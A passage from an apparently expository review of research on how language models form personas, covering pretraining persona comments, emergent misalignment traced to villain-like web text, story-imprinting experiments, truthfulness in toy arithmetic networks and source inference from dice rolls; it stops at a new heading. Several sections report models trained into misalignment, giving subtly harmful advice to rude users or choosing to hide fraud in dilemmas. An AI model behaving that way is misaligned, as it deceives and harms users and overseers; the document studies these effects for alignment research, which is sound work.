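Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe AIs from the outside, whereas Minder and colleagues had their persona speak in the first person. They inserted a short comment at a random point in about 10 percent of the pretraining documents. In each comment, the persona responded to the text so far in light of a written list of values, called a constitution. A marker before each comment showed that the speaker had changed. The comments averaged only 53 tokens, but there were about 51 million of them, so the same persona appeared in the middle of very different texts.

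A Qwen model wrote the comments, so they come from human writing only indirectly, though most of the documents around them were ordinary web text. The experiment shows that developers can design a persona and put it into pretraining, but it can't show that a network could learn one without human writing.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether timing matters. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only in the final stage. After giving both models the same post-training, they tested them on moral dilemmas that the comments had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug, and must either report the fraud or hide it so that patients can keep getting the drug.

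At 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, the model with early comments chose the risky action about 4 percentage points less often than the one with late comments. At 3 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, the gap was 19 points. The gap between early comments and no comments grew from about 2 points to 18, so late comments gave no benefit on these dilemmas at either scale. Both gaps grew sharply, but the comparison covers only two scales, which differ in both model size and amount of text.

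The early comments also changed how the models ranked 16 values. At the larger scale, the models with early comments put truthfulness and justice first, while the others put learning and creativity first. But late comments were enough to make a model better at resisting jailbreaks, attempts to trick it into giving harmful answers.

Tice and colleagues got a different result for timing. When they added their documents about well-behaved AIs only in the last 1 percent of base-model training, the finished chatbot made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.2 percent when the documents were included throughout. Their documents dealt with the same kinds of high-stakes choice as their test, whereas Minder and colleagues' models had to apply general values to new dilemmas. One possible explanation is that late training is enough to teach a model what an AI does in a familiar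 situation but not to give it values that it applies in new ones, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

The early comments lowered the rate of risky choices only if post-training continued the same persona. Minder and colleagues continued it with dialogues in which the Assistant answered in the same voice and appealed to the same constitution. When they used the same user prompts with ordinary answers, the early comments no longer lowered the rate. Reusing the marker from pretraining before the Assistant's words made little difference.

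They then removed from post-training every dialogue that cited a particular article of the constitution, and did this separately for five articles. On average, the model with early comments cited the missing article 21 percent as often as it did after full post-training. A model that had never seen the comments didn't cite it at all. The Assistant had therefore picked up citations that only the pretraining persona had made.

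The comments' point of view may also matter. At the smaller scale, Minder and colleagues replaced the comments with third-person ones or with plain summaries of the text. On a test of following the constitution, models trained on either version scored close to a model trained without comments. A model may learn a speaker's values better from what the speaker says than from a description of those values, although Tice and colleagues' results show that descriptions can also work.

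### Villains on the web

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with a bad character and looking for text that might have produced it. They created the character through emergent misalignment, by fine-tuning copies of four open chatbots on subtly harmful advice. They fine-tuned other copies on good advice, then used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active in the harmful copies. Steering with one of these features made 62 percent of Gemma 3 27B's answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning.

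The researchers then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked the documents by how strongly they activated 23 such features. The top documents included fan-site descriptions of villains, writing about domination and submission, and first-person accounts of abuse. Features for sarcasm responded to mocking documents on unrelated subjects, so part of a bad character may be a style of writing found all over the web.

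This doesn't prove that the models learned the features from documents like these. A feature for villains will respond to a page about a villain no matter where the model learned about villains. The models' pretraining data is also secret, so Vetter and colleagues had to search a public collection that probably resembles it.

They therefore tested whether training on the documents could bring out the bad character. For three of the features, they selected 1,000 high-ranking documents and had a model write a user's question for each, so that the document could serve as the Assistant's reply. Another model cleaned up the formatting but kept the content, tone and meaning. Fine-tuning on these pairs didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, in a model whose answers were incoherent 32 percent of the time.

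In a second version, GPT-4o-mini used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. With this version, 10.4 percent of Gemma 3 27B's answers were misaligned and just under 10 percent were incoherent. When the inspiration came from random web documents instead, 4.0 percent were misaligned. The documents' subject matter therefore affected the misalignment rate, but only when a model had used them to write new answers.

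These results don't show that dialogue matters more than content, because both versions were dialogues in which the user asked a question and the Assistant replied. The reply was a web page in the first version, perhaps a description of a villain, and an answer in the second. The prediction rule from the persona selection model can explain why the results differed, because someone who recites a fan page about a villain is probably a fan, while someone who gives villainous advice may well be a villain. Vetter and colleagues similarly interpret the new answers as attaching an existing persona to the Assistant.

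Another explanation is that a machine wrote the successful answers, and chatbots may learn more readily from text phrased like their own. Vetter and colleagues note that every dataset known to cause emergent misalignment through fine-tuning came from a language model. Fine-tuning on harmful answers that people wrote to the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

### What a chatbot picks up from stories

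*Story Imprinting* tests more directly whether a human character in a story can influence the Assistant. The experimenters fine-tuned chatbots on thousands of short machine-written stories in which one person asks another for help. In one set of 6,000 stories, the helper was kind and competent in all but 100. In those 100, the other person insulted him and he began giving subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After training on this set, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations where the user became rude and in none where the user stayed polite. Before this training, it did so in 0.3 percent of the rude conversations.

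A second experiment separated dialogue from narration. The experimenters generated the dialogue first and then added the narration, so they could change how a helper felt without changing what he said. Every helper gave good advice about spreadsheets, but in some stories his fingers paused over the keyboard when spreadsheets came up, and in others he reached for it eagerly. After training on these stories, Kimi-K2.6 had to choose between working on a spreadsheet and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 66 percent of the time if the helpers had seemed to like spreadsheets, 43 percent if the narration was neutral, and 16 percent if they had seemed to dislike them.

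The preference also spread to tasks that weren't in the stories. Models trained on stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets chose logic puzzles over recommending comforting books or films 61 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for models trained on neutral stories. Models can therefore pick up a trait from narration even when no character states it.

Some characters influenced the chatbot more than others. In another set of stories, when someone told a character not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The experimenters also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The chatbot picked up the helpful characters' habit about 50 percent of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10 percent of the time. When a system prompt made the chatbot dismissive, it favored the dismissive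 characters' habit.

The experimenters used the same method to look for less obvious similarities. They wrote stories in which a sweatshirt or a cup revealed the helper's university, and changed only the university's name. GPT-4.1 adopted the habits of helpers from elite universities 50 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for other helpers. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not influence behavior significantly more than stories about people. If the same is true in pretraining, a patient doctor in a novel could affect the Assistant as much as a fictional robot does.

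These results are hard to explain with the persona selection model. A story about two people doesn't give any direct evidence about the Assistant, and a sudden interest in bees doesn't belong to any familiar type of character. *Story Imprinting* proposes instead that when the network's internal state in a conversation resembles its state at the same point in the stories, it tends to continue in the same way.

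The stories were not much like literature, since they were about 500 to 1,000 words long and had no clear plot. In most of the experiments, the Assistant wrote the story at a user's request, so the training was partly about what the Assistant writes. A base model trained on the stories as plain documents showed a similar pattern, but the effect was much weaker when the experimenters mixed the stories with text like that used in pretraining.

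Tice and colleagues found that longer fiction reduced misaligned choices much less than their documents about well-behaved AIs did. In place of those documents, they tried classic novels rewritten to include a good AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion, and new stories about a virtuous being with an invented name. However, the original documents resembled the test questions, while most of a novel is about other characters, scenery and plot. The result suggests that novels are an inefficient way to teach a model about a particular dilemma, but it doesn't show that fiction contributes little to characters in general.

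### What would isolate fiction?

These experiments all add text or search through it. No published study seems to have removed fiction or dialogue from pretraining and then checked which characters the model can still represent. Researchers have trained models only on computer code or only on children's stories, but apparently not to answer this question. Moskvoretskii and colleagues made persona vectors from descriptions, dialogues and stories, but the models they used had already learned from all three kinds of text.

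Models trained on historical text come closest to answering this question. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. This training text excludes the web and nearly all writing about AI but includes a great deal of fiction. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on web text, and ask how much of what we know about language models reflects human culture in general rather than the web. The two models would be well suited to comparing personas, but the published comparison so far covers only language understanding, arithmetic and knowledge.

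Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, likewise tested knowledge and language understanding, and measured how improbable events after 1913 were under their model. *Chronologic* (2026) comes closer to testing character, by checking whether a model can answer as, for example, an American fashion writer in the 1870s would, with the right facts, perspective and style. But a model could pass by imitating period prose, without representing traits that would stay consistent in other situations. Asking a modern chatbot to pretend it is 1870 wouldn't replace a historical model, because such a prompt doesn't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

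Post-training can also reintroduce modern characters. Levine and colleagues first trained talkie to converse using etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books. But they then used one Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller version answered in listicles. Comparisons of where characters come from should therefore begin with base models.

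A direct test could use four base models of the same size, trained on equal amounts of text from one large library. The first would train on all kinds of text. The second would train on text without fiction, but with real conversations such as interviews and court transcripts. The third would train on text that included fiction but had all dialogue removed, so only the narration of a novel would remain. The fourth would train on text with neither fiction nor dialogue. The replacement text would have to match the removed text in period and subject as closely as possible, and each model would need several training runs to show how much results vary by chance.

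Experimenters could then look for persona vectors in each model and test whether steering with them changes several behaviors together. The tests would have to include letters and diaries as well as stories, because a model that has never seen a story may continue one badly even if it represents people well. If fiction is necessary, the second and fourth models should lack effective vectors. If writing by many different people is enough, all four models should have them, though perhaps not as early in training as OLMo-3 did.

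Training on dialogue alone would be harder, because little old text is recorded speech. In Luo and colleagues' collection of 54 billion tokens, parliamentary debates, court proceedings and a small set of dialogues make up about 230 million tokens, or about 0.4 percent. That is far too few to train a model of the same size. Scanned books make up more than 99 percent of the collection, and anyone who wanted the conversations in its novels would first have to separate them from the narration.

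## Can a network trained only on arithmetic learn something like a persona?

Apart from the small network that learned Andreas's invented encyclopedia, the models described so far all learned from human writing, either directly or through text by other models. About two years before researchers began extracting persona vectors, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) designed an arithmetic experiment that used neither prose nor human authors. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, they wanted to explain why language models can distinguish true statements from false ones even though nobody labels their training text.

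### Personas, agents and statements

Joshi and colleagues describe the origin of a text on three levels. A persona produces agents, and each agent produces statements. An agent might be a newspaper or a health agency, with its own beliefs and style, and a persona is what a group of similar agents have in common. With *λ* for the persona, *θ* for the agent and *x* for the statement, this becomes

P(*x*) = Σ_λ Σ_θ P(*λ*) × P(*θ* | *λ*) × P(*x* | *θ*)

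The top level matters because no source is an authority on everything. A health agency may be reliable about vaccines and never mention interest rates, while a financial newspaper does the opposite. A network that represented only separate agents would have no basis for connecting the agency's true statements with the newspaper's. If reliable sources also tend to write formally, or agree on certain facts, the network can group them. It can then predict what a member of the group will say about a subject that is missing from that member's text in the training data.

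Under this hypothesis, truthfulness should therefore carry over from one subject to another only if the truthful agents in the training data have something in common.

### One operator, two meanings

Each line of the arithmetic data named an agent and gave an equation. The equation used an invented operator with two possible meanings, and the experimenters chose one at random to call true. In one version of the data, both meanings added the two numbers plus a constant, which differed between the meanings.

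Suppose the true meaning of the operator ★ adds an extra 12 and the false meaning adds an extra 40. Agent A is truthful and agent C is not, so typical lines would be

A | 30 ★ 25 = 67

C | 30 ★ 25 = 95

because 30 + 25 + 12 = 67 and 30 + 25 + 40 = 95. No agent was completely consistent. Each had its own probability of using the true meaning of each operator, between 0.8 and 1 where it was truthful and between 0 and 0.2 where it was not. If A's probability is 0.9, it writes 95 one time in ten.

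Joshi and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind current language models, to predict these lines. They started from random weights and used no other data.

### Agents with and without a group

The experimenters compared two designs. In the first, two agents were truthful on every operator and two were untruthful on every operator. In the second, each of the four agents was truthful on a separate set of operators, so there was no group of truthful agents.

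They then trained a linear probe on the activations at the equals sign to predict whether the network's answer would be truthful. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. With 8, 12, 16 or 20 operators, it scored higher when the truthful agents formed a group. Without a group, its scores also varied more between runs.

However, the probe could have succeeded without detecting anything like truthfulness. In the grouped data, A and B are nearly always truthful and C and D hardly ever are, so a probe that only detected the agent's name would also work on new operators.

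A second experiment gives better evidence because it tests the network's own answers. It had seven agents and four operators. Agents A, B and C appeared with all four operators, while D, E, F and G appeared with only three. G was truthful on all three operators, D was untruthful on all three, and E and F were in between. The network then had to predict how D, E, F and G would use the fourth operator.

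The network couldn't derive the answers from the other operators, because the operators' meanings were unrelated. For example, one operator's true meaning was to double the first number and keep the first two digits of the result. Its false meaning was to add the last digit of the two numbers' sum to the first two digits of the second number. For 57 and 38, the true meaning gives 11 and the false meaning gives 43.

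The two designs differed only in agents A, B and C. In the grouped design, A and B were truthful on all four operators and C on none. The network then tended to predict truthful answers for G and untruthful ones for D, and these predictions varied much less across ten runs than those for E and F. In the other design, A, B and C were each truthful on two operators, with little overlap. The network's predictions then had no clear pattern, and it predicted untruthful answers even for G, the most truthful of D, E, F and G.

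The difference makes sense because, in the grouped data, every agent that appears with all four operators treats the fourth as it treats the other three. G's record on three operators is therefore good evidence of how it will treat the fourth. In the ungrouped data, an agent's record on some operators is weak evidence of how it will use another. Joshi and colleagues attribute the false answers for G to the agent most similar to G, which was untruthful on the fourth operator.

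The same explanation works for the grouped data, where the agents most similar to G are A and B, both truthful on the fourth operator. The network may therefore have represented a truthful group or treated each new agent like its nearest neighbor. These two possibilities are hard to tell apart with only three fully observed agents.

### How close is this to a persona?

Joshi and colleagues also asked whether the network chooses a meaning first and then calculates, or calculates both answers and then chooses. They trained probes to read a digit of each answer from the last layer. For agent G, the probes were right 100 percent of the time for the truthful answer and 79 percent for the untruthful one. For agent D, they were right 93 and 96 percent of the time. Probes for the answer to an unrelated operation did much worse, at about 46 and 25 percent on average. The network therefore seems to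 calculate both answers for every agent, so an agent's truthfulness mainly affects which one the network gives.

The grouped network does well on three of the five tests for a persona. One setting affects the answers for several operators, changing the agent's name switches the setting without changing the weights, and the setting extends to an operator that the agent never used in training.

It does less well on the other two. Every line names its agent, so the network never has to infer who is speaking from the text. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that a real language model would have to do this. Over the whole of training, the network learns how G behaves and can store this in its weights. They also read the network's internal state without trying to alter it, so the experiment includes no steering.

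The agents have only one trait, and the network learns nothing about why an agent is untruthful. Agent C has no goals and never describes itself. Even "truthful" is only the experimenters' label. They could have swapped the labels of the two meanings without changing the lines, so the network could learn only which answers tend to go together.

### Truthfulness in a chatbot

Joshi and colleagues ran a parallel test on Alpaca, an early open chatbot that had learned from ordinary text. They used TruthfulQA, the set of questions that people often answer wrongly and that language models answered better as Professor Smith. The researchers fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80 percent of the questions and tested it on the rest. The questions had no facts in common, so learning that blood type doesn't affect personality, for instance, shouldn't help anyone judge whether one day's weather is good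 evidence about the climate.

| Fine-tuning data | Truthful on TruthfulQA, automatic judge | Truthful on TruthfulQA, human judges | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 32% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 58% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 7% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (ordinary trivia) | 24% | 15% | 45% |
| MS MARCO (ordinary questions) | 38% | 21% | 49% |

Fine-tuning on the two control sets of ordinary questions didn't make Alpaca more truthful, so practice at answering questions can't explain the rise from 39 to 74 percent. Fine-tuning on 20 percent of TruthfulQA worked about as well as fine-tuning on 80 percent, as one might expect if Alpaca already represented truthful speakers and only had to start answering like one.

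But many of the questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so Alpaca may have partly learned to contradict the question. On the separate misconceptions, true answers raised truthfulness by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 10 points, while false answers lowered it by 23. The evidence that untruthfulness spreads is therefore stronger than the evidence that truthfulness does, and the spread of untruthfulness resembles emergent misalignment.

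Joshi and colleagues could also use Alpaca's activations, before it began to answer, to predict whether its answer would be truthful. Their best probe had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalizes both misses and false alarms, of about 65 percent, which was better than guessing but still left many answers incorrectly predicted.

### Does truth have an advantage?

In the arithmetic experiment, the true and false meanings were about equally hard to learn. Joshi and colleagues ask whether truth might be simpler than falsehood in real text. If it is, a network could have another way to tell them apart.

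Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with networks trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, with solutions written out in English. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. Nothing indicated who had written which solution, so a network that matched the frequencies in its data would favor the correct one half the time. To measure the preference, Krestnikov compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors the program could have made.

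When the errors were random, the largest of the four main networks, with 86 million weights, gave the correct solution 59 percent of this total. The smaller networks showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5 and 48.8 percent, depending on the network's size. It fell below 50 percent mostly because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The correct solution did get more than half against one other false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a solution. Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this exception.

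These results suggest that networks can favor truth over disorganized errors but have little general tendency to favor it over a consistent falsehood. An agent that always uses the same wrong meaning should be about as easy to learn as a truthful one.

A network can nevertheless learn which sources are worth learning from. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on definitions that linked made-up names to famous people. Each definition was marked with one of two random strings of letters. The first marked definitions that agreed with the other training examples, and the second marked definitions that contradicted them. When the models later saw new definitions, they learned somewhat more from those marked with the first string. The main experiment used a model already trained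 on human text, but they report the same effect in models trained from scratch, where a label also identified the source.

### Inferring the source without a name

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) removed the labels in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. They begin by observing that falsehoods tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two reported events from the same article were both false about twice as often as if falsehoods were scattered at random.

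Their artificial data had the same property. Each line contained two facts, and each fact paired a subject with an attribute, as one might pair France with Paris. Either both attributes were correct or both were random. A network that has learned the facts can check the first pair and use the result to set its confidence in the second. This saves one bit per line if half the lines are true, but only about 0.08 bits if 99 percent are.

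A one-layer transformer trained on data that was 99 percent true memorized the facts within the first 1,000 batches. For thousands of batches after that, it confidently predicted the correct second attribute even when the first was false. From around 7,500 batches, a linear probe on its activations could separate true lines from false ones, and at about the same time the network became less confident after a false first fact. When every training line was true, this separation didn't appear, although it did in a simplified network with fixed attention.

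Unlike the arithmetic network, this network has to infer what kind of source the facts come from. But each source supplies only two facts, and its only trait is whether they are correct.

Ravfogel and colleagues also looked for the same behavior in Llama-3-8B, which learned from human text. The probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of 4.6 when a statement followed two false sentences instead of two true ones. Steering the activations toward the average for true statements tended to raise it again. Llama's behavior is consistent with the same explanation, though the mechanism may be different.

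### Agents with goals

The untruthful agents in these experiments have no goals. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained networks from scratch to predict agents that do have goals. The agents moved around a grid, or controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and had to visit colored locations in a certain order while avoiding walls. The training data recorded what each agent observed and did, but not where it was going.

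Someone watching an agent walk past a blue square toward a red one can guess that the red one is its goal, and become surer with each step. In the grid world, linear probes on the network's activations likewise gave the agent's actual goal a higher probability as the network processed more of the agent's moves.

Kobayashi and colleagues then altered the activations. For each goal *g*, they trained a matrix *U* that changes the activations *e* at one layer by the rule

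*e* ← *e* + *U*⁽ᵍ⁾*e*

while the network's own weights stayed fixed. Applying the matrices one after another made the network pursue the corresponding goals in turn. It could complete longer sequences than any in its training data, in new orders. Like persona vectors, the matrices worked best near the middle of the network, even though probes could still read the goal in the last layer.

The experimenters trained the matrices on labeled examples that showed better performance than the original data, so the matrices may have added some skill themselves. Still, the experiment shows that a network can infer unstated goals from behavior without any language, and that a fairly simple change to its activations can switch between them. But the goals are temporary. An agent that has reached the red square heads for the next color, and it has no trait that persists across tasks the way a miser's greed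 does.

### Narrow fine-tuning without characters

Emergent misalignment also raises the question of whether the effects of narrow fine-tuning can spread in a network trained on artificial data that depicts no characters. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch on sequences of meaningless items. The sequences came from five domains, each with a different collection of items, and every sequence began with a label for one of six tasks. Every task had two acceptable answers. In one task, for example, the network could give either the last item or the first.

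Each task had two possible answers, which the researchers labeled aligned and misaligned, though neither was better. During pretraining, a program chose between the two at random for each example. The researchers next trained the network to give aligned answers in every task and domain, then fine-tuned it on 160 misaligned answers to one task in one domain. The task was to pick the first item that occurs only once, and the misaligned answer was the first item that occurs more than once.

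Misaligned answers to that task rose by 84 to 93 percentage points in all five domains. They rose by 59 to 78 points in a task about the most and least frequent items, and by 28 to 39 points in the task about the last and first items. They hardly changed in a task about which item made up the majority. Askin and colleagues likewise found that misalignment in chatbots spread more readily to a new subject than to a new kind of task, such as from giving advice to summarizing.

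The persona selection model would not predict this spread in the artificial network, because the program chose each pretraining answer separately. No source consistently gave misaligned answers, so a misaligned answer to one task was no evidence about the others. The tasks may instead have relied on some of the same calculations, so changing one changed the rest. Or the network may have developed a shared switch between aligned and misaligned answers when the researchers trained it to give aligned answers everywhere. Steering gives some support for a shared representation. Adding a single direction to the aligned network's activations cut its aligned answers across all tasks from 96 to 23 percent. Subtracting it from the misaligned network's activations had a much smaller effect, lowering misaligned answers from 42 to 32 percent.

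So when a bad habit spreads after narrow fine-tuning, the spread alone is not evidence of a character. The control experiment with insecure code is better evidence. The same code didn't cause broad misalignment when the user had asked for insecure code, and similar calculations can't easily explain that difference.

No published experiment seems to have trained a network from scratch on data from lasting artificial agents with several linked traits and then fine-tuned it on one of those traits. The arithmetic data could be adapted for this by making agents that use false meanings also round their answers and put the larger number first. A second dataset would contain the same habits, but they would occur independently. One network would be trained on each dataset, and both would then be fine-tuned on false answers alone. If only the first network started rounding, the cause would have to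 be the link between the habits in its training data.

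## Do networks trained on dice rolls and random sequences track their source?

Unlike the equations in Joshi and colleagues' arithmetic data, dice rolls don't come with the name of their source, so a network has to infer which die produced them. Anyone can calculate how strongly a given set of rolls points to each die.

Suppose die A lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time, while die B is fair. Someone picks one of them at random and rolls a six, another six and a three. Each six triples the odds in favor of A, because A rolls sixes three times as often as B. The three multiplies the odds by 0.6, because A rolls threes with probability 1/10 and B with probability 1/6. The odds are then 3 × 3 × 0.6 = 5.4 to 1, so the posterior probability of A is 5.4/6.4, or about 0.84. The probability that the next roll is a six is 0.84 × 1/2 + 0.16 × 1/6, or about 0.45.

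A network could also predict fairly well by counting faces, without identifying the die. If every way of loading a die is equally likely, the best estimate of the probability that a face comes up next is (*n* + 1)/(*t* + 6), where *n* is the number of times it has come up in *t* rolls. After the three rolls above, the estimate for a six is 3/9, or about 0.33.

Identifying the die is the better method as long as the die is A or B. It fails badly with a new die that always lands on one. After ten ones in a row, an observer who considers only A and B possible will be almost sure the die is B and still give a one on the next roll a probability of 1/6. An observer who counts will give it 11/16. A trained network could use either method, and much of the research on artificial sources is about which method it learns.

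### From prompts to hidden sources

This research began with in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) consider a prompt that states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 continues with "Polish". Lists like this are rare in ordinary text, but biographies often give a person's nationality soon after the name. On this account, the examples are evidence about which kind of document the model is continuing, much as rolls are evidence about a die, and don't teach it a new skill.

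To test the idea, Xie and colleagues generated 1,000 artificial documents from five hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. Networks trained on these documents completed prompts more accurately when the prompts contained more or longer examples. The improvement disappeared when all the training documents came from a single process, as expected from the argument about a single die. It also disappeared when the training documents moved between tokens at random, and when the prompts came from processes missing from the training data. LSTMs, an older type of network, did even better than transformers.

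The failure on new processes would be a serious limitation if it held in general. But Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, found that it depends on how many sources the network learns from. Their sources were hidden lists of eight numbers. Within a sequence, the network saw inputs *x* and outputs *y* that followed the rule

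*y* = *w* · *x* + noise

where *w* is the hidden list, and it had to predict each output. With up to about 64 lists in the training data, the network behaved like an observer who considers only those lists possible, and it predicted badly when the list was new. The behavior changed somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 lists. Above this threshold, more training data brought the network closer to ridge regression, a statistical method that is optimal in this setting when *w* could be any list at all.

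This made the network slightly less accurate on the lists it had trained on. A perfect predictor of its training data would have relied only on those lists, however many there were, and done worse on new ones.

These experiments measured only the networks' predictions. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for the posterior in the activations. They trained a transformer on tokens from a hidden Markov model with three states. A posterior over three states is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner means certainty about one state. For the process they chose, the posteriors an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

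Shai and colleagues used linear regression to find the flat slice of the network's 64-dimensional activations that best matched the correct posteriors. The activations formed the same fractal in this slice. When they shuffled the posteriors among the inputs and repeated the regression, all the points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression couldn't have created the pattern by itself.

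Another of their processes emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can hold different beliefs about the state of this process (posteriors) that give the same probabilities for the next bit but different ones for later bits. The network represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its activations closely matched distances between the posteriors (*R*² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but matched differences in next-bit predictions much less well (*R*² = 0.31). The network retained information it would need for later predictions, even though training scored each prediction only on the next token.

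The hidden state in these processes can change at every token, which makes it more like a place in a plot than a character. A die that produces a whole sequence is a better stand-in for a character. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025), Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues argue that a network of any design must adapt to its context to predict such lasting sources well. When a sequence could come from any of several sources, each token reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about which one produced it, so a network that predicts as well as that observer must also improve as the sequence goes on. Riechers and colleagues calculated how fast the errors should fall for several simple processes, and their transformers approached those curves during training.

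### Weighted mixtures of sources

In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong trained small transformers from scratch on three kinds of data and studied their predictions and activations together. Each dice sequence was 128 rolls of one six-sided die with randomly chosen loading. The regression data resembled that of Raventós and colleagues, with hidden lists of six numbers. In the third kind, each source was a Markov chain, a table of next-token probabilities for each of six possible current tokens.

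For each source *k*, Yan and colleagues define a task vector:

*θ*ₖ = lim (E[*h*ₜ | source *k*] − *μ*ₜ) as *t* → ∞

Here *h*ₜ is the network's activation at position *t* in one layer, *μ*ₜ is the average activation at that position over all sources, and E[*h*ₜ | source *k*] is the average over sequences from source *k* alone. In practice, the researchers averaged over late positions, where the source is nearly certain. A task vector is a difference between averages, like a persona vector, but it compares one source with all of them instead of comparing a trait with its opposite.

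Earlier in a sequence, when the source is still uncertain, Yan and colleagues propose that the activations are a mixture:

*h*ₜ ≈ *μ*ₜ + Σₖ *β*ₜ,ₖ *θ*ₖ + *ν*(*s*ₜ)

The term *ν*(*s*ₜ) depends only on the current token. The weights *β*ₜ,ₖ are never negative and add up to 1. The main claim is that they approximate the posterior. If A and B were the only dice, the activations after rolling six, six and three should contain about 0.84 times A's task vector plus 0.16 times B's. With three sources, the task vectors form the corners of a triangle, and the activations should start near its center and move toward the correct corner as evidence accumulates.

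With three sources in the training data, this is roughly what happened for all three kinds of data, most clearly in the middle layers. In the Markov chain network, the weights accounted for 98 percent of the variation in the true posterior, and the largest weight belonged to the most probable source at nearly every position tested. With random vectors of the same length, the weights accounted for 16 percent of the variation, and the largest belonged to the most probable source 72 percent of the time. The researchers could also recover the task vectors by clustering activations without information about which source produced each sequence, so the labels didn't impose the pattern.

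Yan and colleagues tested whether the weights affect the network's predictions by replacing them with randomly chosen ones and letting the network finish its calculation. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical, to compare the network's output with the prediction the new weights implied. Replacing the weights reduced the average divergence from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the regression task, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

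A control experiment shows that each corner of the triangle corresponds to a particular source. When the researchers swapped two of the Markov chain network's task vectors, steering reduced the divergence only to 0.14, although the vectors still lay in the same plane. When they assigned all three vectors to the wrong sources, the divergence stayed at 0.20.

This is a more exact test than steering a chatbot with a persona vector. Someone who adds an evil vector can check that the answers become more evil, but can't calculate how evil they should be. Every point in the triangle of dice has a correct probability for each face, and the steered network's probabilities came close to the correct ones.

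### A die the network has never seen

Yan and colleagues then made the training data more varied by adding up to 1,024 rare sources, which together produced 10 percent of the sequences. Three main sources still produced the other 90 percent. With only a few rare sources, the networks behaved like an observer who identifies the source from a known set. With many, they behaved more like an observer who estimates an unfamiliar source from the context, as one might estimate a die's odds by counting how often each face comes up.

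The number of sources had only an indirect effect, because adding rare sources left less training data from each one. When the researchers kept each rare Markov chain's share of the data constant, the network continued to identify sources even with 256 rare ones. A network seems to rely on estimation when it has too little data on each source to memorize it.

Estimation also used a different part of the activations. In the networks trained on many sources, the activations for unfamiliar sources were nearly perpendicular to the plane of the main task vectors. That alone is weak evidence, since random directions are usually nearly perpendicular too, but the separation developed during training. In the Markov chain network, the directions that mattered for unfamiliar sources initially overlapped with the plane five to nine times as much as expected by chance. The overlap fell to chance level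 as the network learned to handle new sources.

The researchers also suppressed each part of the activations separately and measured how much worse the network performed. In the table, 100 percent means that the network lost all the benefit of the context, and higher values mean that it did even worse.

| Data | Task-vector plane suppressed: main sources | Task-vector plane suppressed: unfamiliar sources | Perpendicular directions suppressed: main sources | Perpendicular directions suppressed: unfamiliar sources |
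|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Suppressing random directions worsened performance by only 2 to 3 percent, so the network appears to have separate mechanisms for recognizing a familiar source and for estimating a new one. If language models work similarly, the idea of selecting a persona describes only how they handle familiar kinds of people. However, an unfamiliar person is much harder to estimate than a die. The perpendicular directions in the dice network mostly tracked how often each face had come up so far, and a network could not predict an unfamiliar person's behavior from a comparably simple record.

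### When the source changes partway through

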